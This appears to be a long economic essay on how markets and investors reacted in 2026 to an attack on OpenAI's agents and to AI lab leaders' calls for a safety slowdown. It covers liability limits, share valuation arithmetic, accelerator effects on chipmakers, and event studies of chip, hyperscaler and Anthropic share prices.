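OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July 2026. Within days, AI executives and policy experts were demanding a fuller account, as Forlini reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The incident was an embarrassing failure for a company that wanted businesses to trust its agents with long tasks.

Customers kept buying from OpenAI. Its revenue in the third quarter, most of which came after the disclosure, rose nearly 50% from the previous quarter to $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Mills reported in late September that OpenAI's sales to businesses had more than doubled since July. Mills also put the company's run rate at almost $70 billion, well above the later figure of about $50 billion. Blake's *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue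 Hits $10B* (2026) attributes part of that gap to different accounting.

The Straits Times attributes the growth to new models, aggressive price cuts and a greater focus on agents, the kind of product that had gone wrong. OpenAI might have grown faster, or cut its prices less, without the attack. Still, these figures suggest that businesses don't quickly abandon a lab after a safety failure.

OpenAI's sales stopped growing in October and November. Forlini cites reports that partly attribute this to the poor reception of GPT-6.2, and also points to strong competition from Anthropic, Google and Amazon. Lost trust may have contributed, but customers' published complaints were about how well the model worked.

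Investors were also still willing to fund the company in November, when it was completing a round that valued it at $1.25 trillion and had raised the first $11 billion, The Straits Times reported. By early December it was struggling to raise the $20 billion it wanted, even after lowering its target valuation. Forlini suggests slowing sales as one reason. OpenAI reportedly still had $130 billion on its balance sheet.

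The shares of OpenAI's backers show no clear damage either. The Nasdaq index, which is mostly technology shares, rose on the day of the disclosure and fell by 0.57% the next day. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as market awaits key earnings* (2026) attributes that fall to worries about company results, tariffs and oil, and doesn't mention OpenAI. Venema's *Nasdaq Soars 679 Points as Microsoft Pops* (2026) reports that Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, had a record surge on 30 July after strong results.

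Shares in SoftBank, another large shareholder, fell by more than 5% in early trading on 24 July, when Japanese shares were falling generally, according to 每日经济新闻's *软银集团股价跌超5%* (2026). A week later they rose by 14%, the same outlet reported in *软银集团股价上涨14%* (2026). Neither article gives a cause. These movements don't rule out a small effect, because other news was moving the same shares.

Share prices responded more clearly to bad news about sales. Microsoft's shares fell by more than 3% in December after a report that OpenAI's revenue was below target, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Shares Slide 3% as Report OpenAI Is Missing Revenue Targets* (2026).

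The attack is a weak test of how markets would treat a serious accident, because it did so little damage. It alarmed Amodei, but investors had much less reason to react, because a near miss affects a company's value only if customers leave, regulators act or people expect the next accident to be expensive for the company.

### A company can lose no more than it is worth

Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and could cause a catastrophe that does $10 trillion of harm, including the destruction of the company itself. Releasing a new model would earn it $20 billion but add a 1% chance of that catastrophe (all the numbers are invented). Shareholders aren't liable for the company's debts, so they can lose only what their shares are worth. Their expected loss is therefore 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, while the total expected harm is $100 billion.

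| | Company's owners | Everyone, including the owners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain from the release | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Expected loss from catastrophe | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| Result | $10 billion better off | $80 billion worse off |

The owners would profit from a release that leaves the world worse off. They would also refuse to spend more than $10 billion on a precaution that removed the danger, although the precaution would be worth $100 billion to the world as a whole. A court could order the company to pay $10 trillion, or even $20 trillion, without changing this, because the company could not pay. Steven Shavell described this problem in general terms in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

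Smaller accidents don't have this problem. If the possible harm were $100 billion, the company could pay for all of it, and a 1% chance of it would cost the owners $1 billion on average, the same as the expected harm. So liability can work well for the great majority of accidents but fail for the ones that worry Amodei most.

The company has even less incentive to be careful if victims may be unable to prove who harmed them. A criminal might use several companies' models to plan one attack, or AI agents might spread through computers whose owners never learn where the agents came from. Suppose that in the $10 trillion case the company would survive unless a court held it responsible, and that the chance of such a ruling was only one in five. The owners' expected loss would fall from $10 billion to $2 billion. Penalties can also discourage honesty, because a lab that expects a lawsuit over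 every incident it reports has a reason to look less closely for incidents, unless the penalty for hiding them is larger.

Investors that own a little of almost every listed company, such as pension funds, would lose heavily if an AI catastrophe damaged the whole economy, so they might willingly give up some of an AI lab's profit to avoid one. But they cannot outvote the founders of Anthropic or Meta.

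## In theory, whose shares would a slowdown hurt?

A slowdown would affect some AI shares differently from others, because one company's spending is another's revenue. When a cloud company cancels a data centre, a chipmaker loses a sale, but the cloud company keeps the money it would have spent. To estimate what either company's shares should then be worth, investors start with the cash the company will produce.

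### What a share is worth

In his teaching slides, Damodaran (2025), a finance professor at New York University, values a business by adding up the cash it should produce in every future year, with later and riskier cash counting for less:

value = CF₁/(1 + r) + CF₂/(1 + r)² + … + CFₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ

- CF₁ is the cash that investors expect in the first year, after running costs, taxes and new equipment. CF₂ is the cash they expect in the second year, and so on.
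- r is the discount rate, the yearly return that investors want for waiting and for taking the risk.
- n is the number of years.

The shares are worth this amount plus any spare cash, minus the company's debts.

At a discount rate of 10%, $110 is worth $100 today if it arrives in a year and about $42 if it arrives in ten. That rate is reasonable for AI companies. Damodaran's NYU Stern dataset, *Cost of Equity and Capital (US)* (2026), gives averages of 10.55% for American chipmakers, 10.66% for internet software companies and 9.34% for other business software.

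A slowdown can change a company's value only by changing how much cash investors expect from it, when they expect that cash, or how risky it seems. A company that stops building has more cash immediately, but its reported profit hardly changes at first because its accounts spread capital spending over several years.

### Chipmakers depend on how fast capacity grows

Suppose the world's data centres have 100 units of computing capacity (the numbers are invented). Their owners want to add 40 this year and replace 20 that have become obsolete, so they buy 60. If they add only 10, they buy 30. Chip sales halve, although capacity still rises by 10%.

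The gap widens in the second year. If capacity keeps growing by 40% a year and a fifth of it needs replacing, customers buy 84 units. If it grows by 10%, they buy 33.

Economists call this the accelerator effect, and *Business Acceleration and the Law of Demand* (Clark, 1917) gave an early account of it. Mises Daily, a free-market publication, objects that the theory assumes suppliers can sell to only one industry. A maker of memory chips could indeed sell more to phone companies if data centres bought fewer, but Nvidia has no other market nearly large enough for its AI processors.

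Real capacity has grown much faster than in the example. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. If a stock of 100 units becomes 300 in a year, at least 200 of the units sold added to the stock. Computing power per dollar also rises about 30% a year, so the same spending would buy 260 units the next year. The stock would nearly double, to about 560, with no growth in chipmakers' revenue.

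Flat or slowly growing revenue can cause a large fall in a share price. Suppose a chipmaker makes $10 billion of profit this year, all of it in cash. Investors expect profit to grow by 25% a year for five years, after which they expect the company to be worth 15 times its annual profit. At a 10% discount rate, the company is worth about $359 billion today. If investors come to expect profit growth of 10% a year instead, its value falls by 44% to $200 billion, even though profit still rises every year.

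Forecasts already showed spending growth slowing before AI leaders called for restraint. In July 2026 the bank UBS expected hyperscalers' capex to rise by 76% that year, 25% the next and 6% in 2028, as Masoni (2026) reports in *Analysis-Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*. The companies have since raised their spending plans. But at the time, the research firm Empirical Research saw a mismatch between those capex forecasts and the revenue analysts expected for suppliers. It said that either the hyperscalers would have to spend more than forecast or the suppliers would have to find growth elsewhere.

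A slowdown could also lower chip prices by easing the shortage that lets chipmakers charge more. If orders fall from 60 units to 30 and each unit sells for 20% less, revenue falls by 60%. In November, the research firm SemiAnalysis cut its forecasts of spending on AI chips in 2028–2030 by 28–41%, mostly because it expected lower prices, according to a summary by the newsletter 456X Semi-AI (2026), *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook*. Most of the cut was to spending on Nvidia's chips. The main underlying reasons were slower growth in the labs' sales and tighter financing, not safety, but a long safety slowdown could cause both.

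How far a chipmaker's shares should fall depends largely on how long orders stay low. If a company worth 20 times its annual profit earns half its usual profit for one year and then recovers fully, it loses about 2.5% of its value. If its profit halves permanently, it loses 50%. If customers only postpone their orders, the loss is even smaller than 2.5%, because the chipmaker still gets the money later.

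### Hyperscalers save cash first and lose sales later

Building data centres has moved a large amount of cash from hyperscalers to their suppliers. Bank of America expected four chip companies, Nvidia, Micron, Broadcom and Applied Materials, to produce $430 billion of free cash flow (the cash left after capex) over 12 months, more than three times as much as two years earlier. The five hyperscalers' combined free cash flow reached a record $260 billion in 2024, but the bank expected it to turn negative, according to Wallstreetcn's *芯片大厂现金流 ↑ vs 云大厂现金流 ↓*.

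Less building would reverse part of that flow. In *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026), Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson said that if AI progress slowed, the hyperscalers would stop building data centres and "just digest what they have". Their revenue could keep growing while their capex fell. He compared this to Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic, when its cash flow surged because it was still filling the ones it had.

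Whether shareholders gain depends on what the cancelled equipment would have earned. Suppose a hyperscaler cancels $100 million of data centre equipment that would have lasted six years. At a 10% discount rate, $23 million a year for six years is worth $100 million today. Cancelling therefore raises the company's value if the equipment would have earned less than $23 million a year after running costs, and lowers it if more.

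Whether a hyperscaler loses money by cancelling equipment also depends on what its rivals do. If the equipment would have earned $25 million a year, its earnings would be worth $109 million today, so a hyperscaler that cancels alone loses $9 million. But if its rivals also build less, computing power becomes scarcer and the company can charge more for what it already owns. Earning just over $2 million extra a year for six years would make up the loss.

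Some evidence suggests that the weakest projects fall below the break-even point. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 but earn only $3.6 trillion of related revenue in that time. The comparison is rough. It leaves out revenue after 2030, when data centres that open in 2029 will earn most of their money, but it also leaves out the running costs that revenue has to cover.

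Luria's argument is strongest for a company with spare capacity, but in late 2026 Oracle's GPUs were nearly all in use and Amazon had a long queue of cloud orders. If a hyperscaler stopped building, data centres already under construction would still add capacity for a year or two. After that, it could increase its cloud sales only by raising prices or using its chips more efficiently.

A slowdown would also affect the hyperscalers differently. Meta uses most of its chips for its own advertising systems and AI models, so it has less cloud revenue to lose. Amazon's and Alphabet's stakes in Anthropic might fall in value. Oracle has signed so many long leases that it could save less than the others by cancelling new projects.

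Neoclouds' shares are most at risk because these companies have large debts, and their shares are worth only what is left after subtracting them. Suppose a neocloud's business is worth $10 billion and it owes $7 billion, so its shares are worth $3 billion. If all the cash from the business arrives a year late, the business is worth about $9.1 billion. The debt is still $7 billion, so the shares are worth $2.1 billion, a fall of 30%.

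### For a lab, arriving late costs less than falling behind

If every lab slows down together, a lab may keep its customers but receive its profits later. Delaying every cash flow by d years multiplies a company's value by 1/(1 + r)^d, where r is the discount rate. At a 10% discount rate, a 90-day delay lowers the value by about 2.3%, and a one-year delay lowers it by about 9%.

Losing customers to rivals costs a lab much more than a delay that affects every lab. If a lab's market share falls permanently from 40% to 30%, and its profits fall in proportion, it loses 25% of its value. Even a fall from 40% to 39% would cost slightly more than a 90-day delay of this kind.

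A lab that slows down alone risks both losses. The technology analyst Dan Ives argued in September that Meta and other developers could use a pause by OpenAI and Anthropic to catch up. Luria thought either every lab would slow down or none would, and he doubted any had started, since none had announced a halt to training.

A shared slowdown could even make models more profitable, because each would have longer to earn back its cost before a better one replaced it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably did not earn enough in its four months as the company's main model to cover what OpenAI spent on research in the four months before its launch. A hypothetical model that cost $4 billion to develop and brought in $800 million a month after the cost of serving customers would lose $800 million if it were replaced after four months, but make $800 million if it lasted six. However, Epoch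 AI points out that a model that loses money can still attract customers and investors, and that the research behind it may help with the next one.

Hsiao (2026), in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, similarly argues that a coordinated slowdown could ease the labs' financial strain. There is no public evidence that their leaders called for one for this reason.

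### What the delay arithmetic leaves out

The 2.3% and 9% figures hold only if a lab's bills are delayed as long as its sales. Many bills would still come due on time, because labs have promised fixed payments for computing power. Suppose a lab's future sales are worth $300 billion today and its future bills $200 billion, so the lab is worth $100 billion. If the sales arrive a year late but the bills come on time, the sales are worth only $273 billion and the lab $73 billion, a fall of 27%.

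Amodei has given an extreme example of this problem. He said that if Anthropic bought $1 trillion of computing power a year because it expected sales to keep growing tenfold, and that growth came a year late, "no hedge on Earth" could save it from bankruptcy (Fortune, 2026). He therefore chose to buy less and risk having too little computing power for customers. A lab that kept selling its existing models during a slowdown would also lose less than the example suggests, since only part of its sales would be late.

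Delays can also add up. If every lab waited an extra 90 days before each new generation of models, the tenth generation would arrive about two and a half years late, and its profits would be worth about 21% less today. Investors who expected one short pause might therefore react much less than those who expected a permanent rule.

Some rivals might ignore the slowdown. Ives noted that China was not slowing down and that the Chinese lab Z.AI had just raised another $5 billion. If American labs all waited 90 days and permanently lost 5% of their sales to foreign rivals as a result, their value would fall by about 7%, compared with 2.3% from the delay alone.

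Cheaper models pose a similar threat. According to MacCarthy and Klaus, many companies are moving some of their work to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Dubach notes in *AI Models Are the New Rebar* that in one comparison, the small Chinese model Qwen 3.5-35B matched the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some tests at about 3% of the price per unit of input text. Matching scores on a few tests don't make two models equally useful. But if open-weight models are six months behind and keep improving while the leading labs pause for 90 days, the gap would shrink to about three months, and the labs would find it harder to charge a premium.

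MacCarthy and Klaus also think that existing models are good enough for almost all ordinary business uses. As evidence, they cite a report that spending on Fable 5, then Anthropic's largest and most expensive model, had levelled off at about 11% of revenue from the company's tools. If they are right, a lab would lose few sales by delaying its next model. But it would be more vulnerable to cheap competitors, because customers who don't need the best model have little reason to pay for it.

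A slowdown might raise a lab's value by making the lab more likely to survive. Suppose investors think there is a 10% chance that an AI disaster will soon wipe the company out. A 90-day delay would raise the company's value if it reduced that chance below 7.9%. This is why a common rule raises each lab's value so much in Gan's model. Investors who consider a disaster very unlikely would mainly see the cost of the delay.

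Investors might worry more about governments than about a slowdown. Erik Kratz of Arena Private Wealth told Reuters in September that "regulatory overreaction" was a greater danger to investors than slower development. If a modest slowdown made a serious accident less likely, it could also make a harsh law less likely. Suppose investors saw a one-in-ten chance of rules that would halve a lab's profits. Removing that danger would raise the lab's value by about 5%, roughly twice what a 90-day delay would cost.

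### Limits on training and limits on building

Slower training would tend to lower the rent that labs pay for computing power by reducing demand, while limits on data centres would tend to raise it by reducing supply. The same company could therefore gain from one kind of slowdown and lose from the other.

| | All labs train more slowly | Companies build fewer data centres |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chipmakers | Orders hold up while customers' use grows quickly, and weaken if it doesn't | Orders fall quickly |
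| Hyperscalers | Rents may fall | They save cash and can charge more for existing capacity |
| Neoclouds | Rents may fall while interest payments stay the same | Existing sites may earn more, but expansion slows |
| Frontier labs | Computing power may get cheaper, and each model sells for longer | Computing power gets more expensive |

MacCarthy and Klaus nevertheless think that limits on building data centres could help the labs. They describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab spends heavily on training because it fears that its rival will. If local opposition makes computing power scarce, either lab is less likely to get ahead by outspending the other, so both can spend less on training and use more of their chips to serve paying customers.

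That result depends on who gets the scarce chips. Two labs with equal access may both slow down, but a lab with much more money or a hyperscaler as its parent could outbid the other and take a lasting lead. Google DeepMind's parent company, for example, owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate.

### Could a slower boom last longer?

Some investors think limits on building would be good for AI shares in the long run. The market analyst Ed Yardeni considers doubts about financing, shortages of electricity and political opposition to data centres "healthy for the durability of the AI boom", as Ma (2026) reports in *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance*. If money is harder to get, companies should choose their projects more carefully and waste less. But Yardeni also warned that shares could fall further if any of these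 limits tightened.

Another analyst, Paul Kedrosky, thinks the political backlash might save AI companies "from themselves". MacCarthy and Klaus illustrate this with an industry that can support 100 new data centres but plans to build 1,000. Stopping the other 900 would save its investors a lot of money.

Economists at Oxford Economics add that slower building would reduce demand for chips and other equipment, easing inflation and some of the upward pressure on long-term interest rates. Lower rates make distant profits more valuable. If a company's cash grows by 4% a year forever, its value is next year's cash divided by r − 0.04, where r is the discount rate. Reducing r from 10% to 9.5% raises that value by 9%, about enough to make up for a one-year delay. A credible safety framework of the kind Kratz described could also lower r.

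However, a longer boom is not necessarily worth more to a chipmaker. The table compares three possible paths for a chipmaker's yearly cash flow, using invented numbers and a 10% discount rate.

| Path | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Value today |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rush, then bust | 60 | 90 | 30 | 20 | 165 |
| Steady building | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 158 |
| Uninterrupted growth | 60 | 90 | 100 | 110 | 279 |

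The rush and steady building both bring in 200 in total, but the rush is worth 4% more because the money arrives sooner. Steady building is better for the chipmaker only if it leads to more orders in the end, for instance because fewer customers go bankrupt. Hyperscalers have more to gain from steady building, since they would pay for the unnecessary data centres built in a rush.

The effect on today's share price depends on which path investors already expect. A limit that produced steady building would cost the chipmaker 4% of the value of these four years if investors expect a bust, and 43% if they expect uninterrupted growth. James Humphries of Mindset Wealth Management told Reuters that the shares of AI chip and infrastructure companies had "long priced in an uninterrupted capex boom", with almost no room for an industry speed limit. In Bank of America's July survey of fund managers,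 82% called chip shares the market's most crowded trade, yet none reported betting against them, according to Masoni.

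## How did markets respond when AI leaders called for a slowdown?

AI leaders called for slower progress twice in the autumn of 2026, on 12 September and 30 November. Economists call such events natural experiments because they can be used to test a theory even though nobody planned them as research. If the theory is right, chipmakers' shares should have fallen after each call and their biggest customers' shares should have held up better. The test is rough because other news was moving the same shares.

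### The Monday after Amodei's first essay

Amodei published his essay on a Saturday and Altman backed him within hours, so investors knew about both before trading began on Monday 14 September. The table shows how prices changed by the end of that day, according to 金融界's *费城半导体一夜暴跌近6%，AI“减速”吓崩了谁？* (2026) and, for ASML, 第一财经's *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元* (2026).

| Share or index | Main business | Change on 14 September |
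| --- | --- | --- |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | Large chip companies | −5.86% |
| Nvidia | AI processors | −3.36% |
| Micron | Memory chips | −5.25% |
| ASML | Machines that make chips | −7.25% |
| Coherent | Optical links between computers | −12.73% |
| Amazon | Hyperscaler | −1.26% |
| Microsoft | Hyperscaler | +1.97% |
| Meta | Hyperscaler | +2.71% |
| Alphabet | Hyperscaler | +3.06% |
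| Nasdaq Composite index | Mostly technology companies | −0.56% |

Nvidia lost about $177 billion of market value in a day. Roytburg reported that Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had already risen by between 1.4% and 2% that morning, and they rose further by the close. The Nasdaq fell so little because these companies are large enough for their gains to offset much of the chipmakers' losses. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by 0.48%. Within it, technology shares lost 1.67%, while communication services, the group that includes Alphabet and Meta, gained 2.79%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026).

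Nvidia fell less than most of its suppliers and smaller rivals. ASML and Lam Research, which sell chipmaking machines, fell by more than 8%. The accelerator effect should hit such companies especially hard, because a chipmaker needs few new machines when its own orders stop growing quickly. 金融界 adds that makers of optical links depend on AI computer clusters getting larger, which is consistent with Coherent's steep fall.

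The 10.29% fall in Skyworks shares is harder to explain this way, because the company mainly makes radio chips for phones and slower AI development should hardly affect it. Investors may have been selling chip shares indiscriminately or reacting to other bad news about the company.

### A rough event study of Nvidia

An event study estimates how much of a share's movement was due to a particular piece of news. Researchers first look at several months of earlier prices to see how the share normally moves with the market. They use that relationship to predict how the share would have moved without the news, then subtract the prediction from what happened. The difference is the abnormal return:

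abnormal return = R − (α + β × M)

- R is the share's actual return on the day.
- M is the market's return on the day.
- β (beta) is the share's sensitivity to the market. If β is 2, the share normally moves by 2% when the market moves by 1%.
- α (alpha) is the share's average return on a day when the market does not move. For a single day it is usually close to zero.

This calculation assumes, rather than estimates from past prices, that Nvidia's β is 1.8 and its α is zero. The S&P 500 fell by 0.48%, so Nvidia should have fallen by 1.8 × 0.48%, or about 0.9%. It actually fell by 3.36%, so its abnormal return was about −2.5%, or roughly $130 billion in market value. The result does not depend much on the assumed β, since it would be −2.9% with a β of 1 and −2.2% with a β of 2.5.

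If we also assume that Nvidia's abnormal return has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, a fall of 2.5% or more would happen by chance on about one day in ten. Economists usually look for a move so large, in either direction, that chance would produce it less than one time in 20. Nvidia's abnormal return would have had to be about −3.9% to meet that standard.

The chip index gives a clearer signal. With a β of 2, its abnormal return was about −4.9%, which would pass the same test if its standard deviation was 2.5 points or less. But the index was very volatile in 2026. It had lost 12% in two days around the start of July, when no AI leader had called for a slowdown. *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days* (Constantin, 2026) attributes that fall to investors moving money from chips to software.

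This method may also understate the essay's effect, because Nvidia is a large part of the market it is compared with. If Nvidia made up 7% of the S&P 500, its own fall would account for about half of the index's fall that day. Subtracting the market's movement then removes some of the essay's effect.

### What else was moving prices

Investors had several other reasons to sell on 14 September. The yield on ten-year US government debt, which influences interest rates throughout the economy, rose above 5% for a time, its highest level since October 2023, according to 정. Oil prices rose by more than 1% after Saudi Arabia shut down an important pipeline. Traders put the chance that the US central bank would raise interest rates that Wednesday at about 90%.

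Higher interest rates tend to hurt the shares of fast-growing companies, but they would not normally push Nvidia down by 3% and Alphabet up by 3% on the same day. By then, a rate rise was also so likely that share prices probably already reflected most of it. Oil and interest rates can help explain why the whole market fell, but they don't explain the gap between chipmakers and hyperscalers well.

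Nvidia's shares had been falling for days before the essay appeared. 第一财经 puts the company's market value at $5.55 trillion on 4 September and $5.08 trillion after the fall on Monday the 14th. Nvidia had therefore lost about 5% of its value before the essay appeared, more than it lost on the Monday. On 10 September the chip index was down 3% at one point, according to 每日经济新闻's *费城半导体指数日内跌3%，美光跌4.11%，英伟达跌2.52%* (2026). Some of Monday's selling may have continued that decline.

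Worries about safety might also have contributed to the earlier fall. Before the essay appeared, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned and warned that AI might kill everyone by the end of the century. Several other insiders, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also recently raised concerns. If these warnings had already led some investors to expect a slowdown, a study of Monday alone would miss part of the effect.

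President Trump said on Monday that the safety threats from AI were "a hoax" and played down the need for regulation, Reuters reported. That made a common rule in the United States look less likely, so the market might have reacted more strongly if he had supported Amodei.

### Three explanations for the split

Gil Luria thinks hyperscalers would save cash by building less. That explains why chip shares fell and why Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft rose, but not why Amazon fell. Amazon's ties to Anthropic might make it more exposed to a slowdown at Anthropic, but Alphabet has similar ties and its shares rose the most.

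Dan Ives's view that other developers would catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic also fits the gains at Meta and Alphabet. But it doesn't explain the chipmakers' losses, because companies trying to catch up would need plenty of chips. Some investors could have expected less building while others expected new companies to take the lead.

Chuck Carlson thought there was not yet much to react to and was waiting for cancelled orders. Emmanuel Cau, who leads European share strategy at Barclays, said investors were asking whether spending on AI would fall, or grow more slowly, for the sake of safety.

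No hyperscaler cut its spending plans for safety reasons that autumn, so by Carlson's standard there was no slowdown. The labs also kept releasing models. By 23 September, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had added two models to its GPT-6 range, according to a headline in 每日经济新闻's *费城半导体指数日内跌2%* (2026).

### Chip shares recovered within about a week

The chip index opened about 1% higher on Tuesday, at 11,250, according to 每日经济新闻's *费城半导体指数涨1%，报11250.38点* (2026). That implies it closed near 11,140 on Monday and near 11,830 on the Friday before the essay. On Thursday the index gained another 3.14%, Nvidia rose 2.54%, and Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet also rose, according to the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体.

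By Tuesday 22 September, six trading days after the fall, the index had reached its highest close since mid-July and the Nasdaq had set a record, according to 每日经济新闻. The index was then near 12,690, about 7% above its level before the essay.

Chip shares might have risen even further without the call for a slowdown, because there was good news about AI at the time. Meta's shares, for example, rose by more than 11% in a day when its AI assistant, Muse, reached the top of the American app chart. The recovery shows that the essay did not start a lasting slump, but not that investors had dismissed it, because a study covering a longer period picks up more of this other news.

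European chip shares continued to recover on 30 September, the day after the labs signed their voluntary accord at the White House. dpa-AFX's *AKTIEN IM FOKUS* (2026) reported the gains and also mentioned Trump's preference for letting the industry regulate itself. The timing fits the idea that investors worried mostly about mandatory limits, though one day's gains during a recovery are weak evidence.

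The chip index rose to 13,218 on 6 October, then fell for eight trading days in a row to 11,137, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close* (2026). It had closed at almost exactly that level on 14 September, but it had recovered its September losses before the October fall began. The October fall drew attention to the cost of financing AI, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Gains 1.61% After Weekly Loss Exceeded 11%* (2026).

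### Investors priced a chance of a slowdown

With no actual slowdown under way on 14 September, investors were reacting to a change in how likely one seemed. In simple terms:

fall in the share price = increase in the chance of a slowdown × loss of value if it happens

We can observe only the fall in Nvidia's share price, so several combinations could explain it. The table shows three that would each produce the abnormal return of −2.5%.

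| Nvidia's loss if the slowdown happens | Increase in its chance that would explain the fall |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 5 percentage points |
| 25% | 10 percentage points |
| 2.5% | 100 percentage points |

The last row assumes that investors went from ruling out a mild slowdown to being certain of one over a weekend, which none seem to have done. The other two rows are more plausible, and in both an actual slowdown would hurt Nvidia's shares 10 or 20 times as much as the call for one did. September's prices are therefore weak evidence of how far chip shares would fall if companies cancelled orders.

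News about demand moved Nvidia's shares more. On 27 August the company forecast that its revenue would grow by about 70% in its 2028 financial year, and its market value rose by $441.5 billion in a day, according to 第一财经. That gain was two and a half times what it lost on 14 September.

### The second call, on 30 November

The leaders of the main labs spoke out again on Monday 30 November, within hours of one another. Amodei published a second essay, this time asking Congress for binding rules. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact (VandeHei and Allen 2026, *AI leaders beg*).

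This time chip shares rose. The index gained 2.74% and Alphabet more than 7%, according to 钛媒体's *美股收评：三大指数集体收涨，Anthropic涨近16%*. Nvidia rose by 1.37% and the S&P 500 by 0.64%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). With the same assumed β of 1.8, Nvidia would be expected to rise by about 1.2%. Its abnormal return was therefore only about 0.2%, so the call had no visible effect on its share price.

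One likely reason is that investors had heard the message before. Share prices respond to surprises, and in the 11 weeks since the first essay there had been no new laws and no real enforcement. Chip shares were also recovering from steep losses. Nvidia was down more than 25% in November even after that day's gain, and an investor looking for a bargain might have cared more about the price than about the essays.

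Alphabet's gain probably had little to do with the call either. *Google holt im KI-Wettlauf auf* (2026) links the gain to the company's progress in the AI race. Alphabet's stake in Anthropic also rose in value that day, but that could explain only a small part of the gain. Anthropic's entire market value grew by roughly $260 billion, and only part of that went to Alphabet's stake. If Alphabet was worth $4 trillion, a 7% gain would have added $280 billion to its own value.

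### Why did Anthropic's shares rise by 16%?

Anthropic had been listed for less than two weeks, so this was the first call for a slowdown that could affect the share price of an independent frontier lab. Its shares rose 15.86% to a record close of $106.45. If a common rule would make every lab more valuable, as it does in Gan's model, the price should have risen. Investors who agreed with Trump's adviser David Sacks that Amodei's plan would favour large labs over start-ups also had a reason to buy.

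*Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations* (Nitzberg, 2026) notes that Anthropic's shares soared on the same day its CEO pushed for federal regulations, but the shares had begun to climb earlier. The table shows their rise over seven consecutive trading days.

| Date | Anthropic's shares | Other news and market moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 November | Rose | AI infrastructure shares fell |
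| 27 November | +10.98% | The Nasdaq rose by 2.31% |
| 30 November | +15.86% | Second call for a slowdown; Anthropic disclosed a new attack on encryption |
| 1 December | +4.05% | Nvidia rose by 2.70%, Microsoft fell by 2.41% |
| 2 December | About +1% | Technology companies called for faster adoption of new encryption |
| 3 December | Rose, passing $123 during the day | Cybersecurity shares surged |
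| 4 December | More than +4% | The chip index fell by 6.4% |

Anthropic's run of gains began on the Wednesday before the call, when its shares closed higher, according to *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher* (Deutscher, 2026). On Friday, after markets had closed for Thanksgiving, the company had its best day since its flotation, according to *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (EconoTimes, 2026). If its shares normally move twice as much as the market, their abnormal return was about 8% on Friday and 15% on Monday. The shares could therefore rise about half as much as they did on Monday without any new call for a slowdown.

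A proper event study of Anthropic was impossible because its shares had traded for only six days beforehand, too few to establish how they normally behaved. Only a small part of the company was available to trade, which can make the price swing more widely. About a third of Monday's gain had come by the time trading opened, at $96.63, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO’s Federal AI Proposal* (2026). Minute-by-minute prices, matched to the exact time the essay was published, would show whether investors bought before or after they could have read it.

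Anthropic also disclosed on Monday that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but the discovery suggested that the unreleased models were very capable. Investors might have bought the shares for that reason, even though the discovery also added to the case for slowing down.

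Later gains have other possible explanations. On Thursday 3 December, shares in the cybersecurity companies Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks were up about 17% at midday as investors considered the push for new encryption, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). By Friday, Anthropic was also reported to be joining the Nasdaq-100 index on 21 December. Funds that track the index would have to buy its shares, which gave other investors a reason to buy first.

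Amodei also confirmed in his second essay that Anthropic had recently pushed back its releases and delayed the main training of its next model by six weeks. These delays gave investors little reason to value the company less. At a 10% discount rate, receiving every future profit six weeks late would lower a company's value by about 1%, which is too small an effect to see on a day when the shares rose by 16%.

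On 4 December Anthropic's shares rose again while Nvidia's fell by almost 8%, 每日经济新闻 reported. That day's bad news was about OpenAI's weak sales and Nvidia's financial controls, although a shared slowdown might produce a similar gap.

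## What do other shocks to AI spending show?

The calls for a slowdown moved share prices without changing what anyone spent. Investors have had stronger reasons to revise their forecasts of AI spending: an election that threatened data-centre construction, a cheap Chinese model, weak sales at OpenAI, and companies that raised or cut their own budgets. Safety was at most a small part of this news, but a safety slowdown could affect share prices in similar ways, through fewer chip orders, slower sales growth or higher costs.

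### Voters turn against data centres

In the US midterm elections on 3 November 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress, and candidates who favoured pausing data-centre construction won the governorships of several states, including Texas. Voters also passed most of the 41 ballot measures to slow construction, according to *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026).

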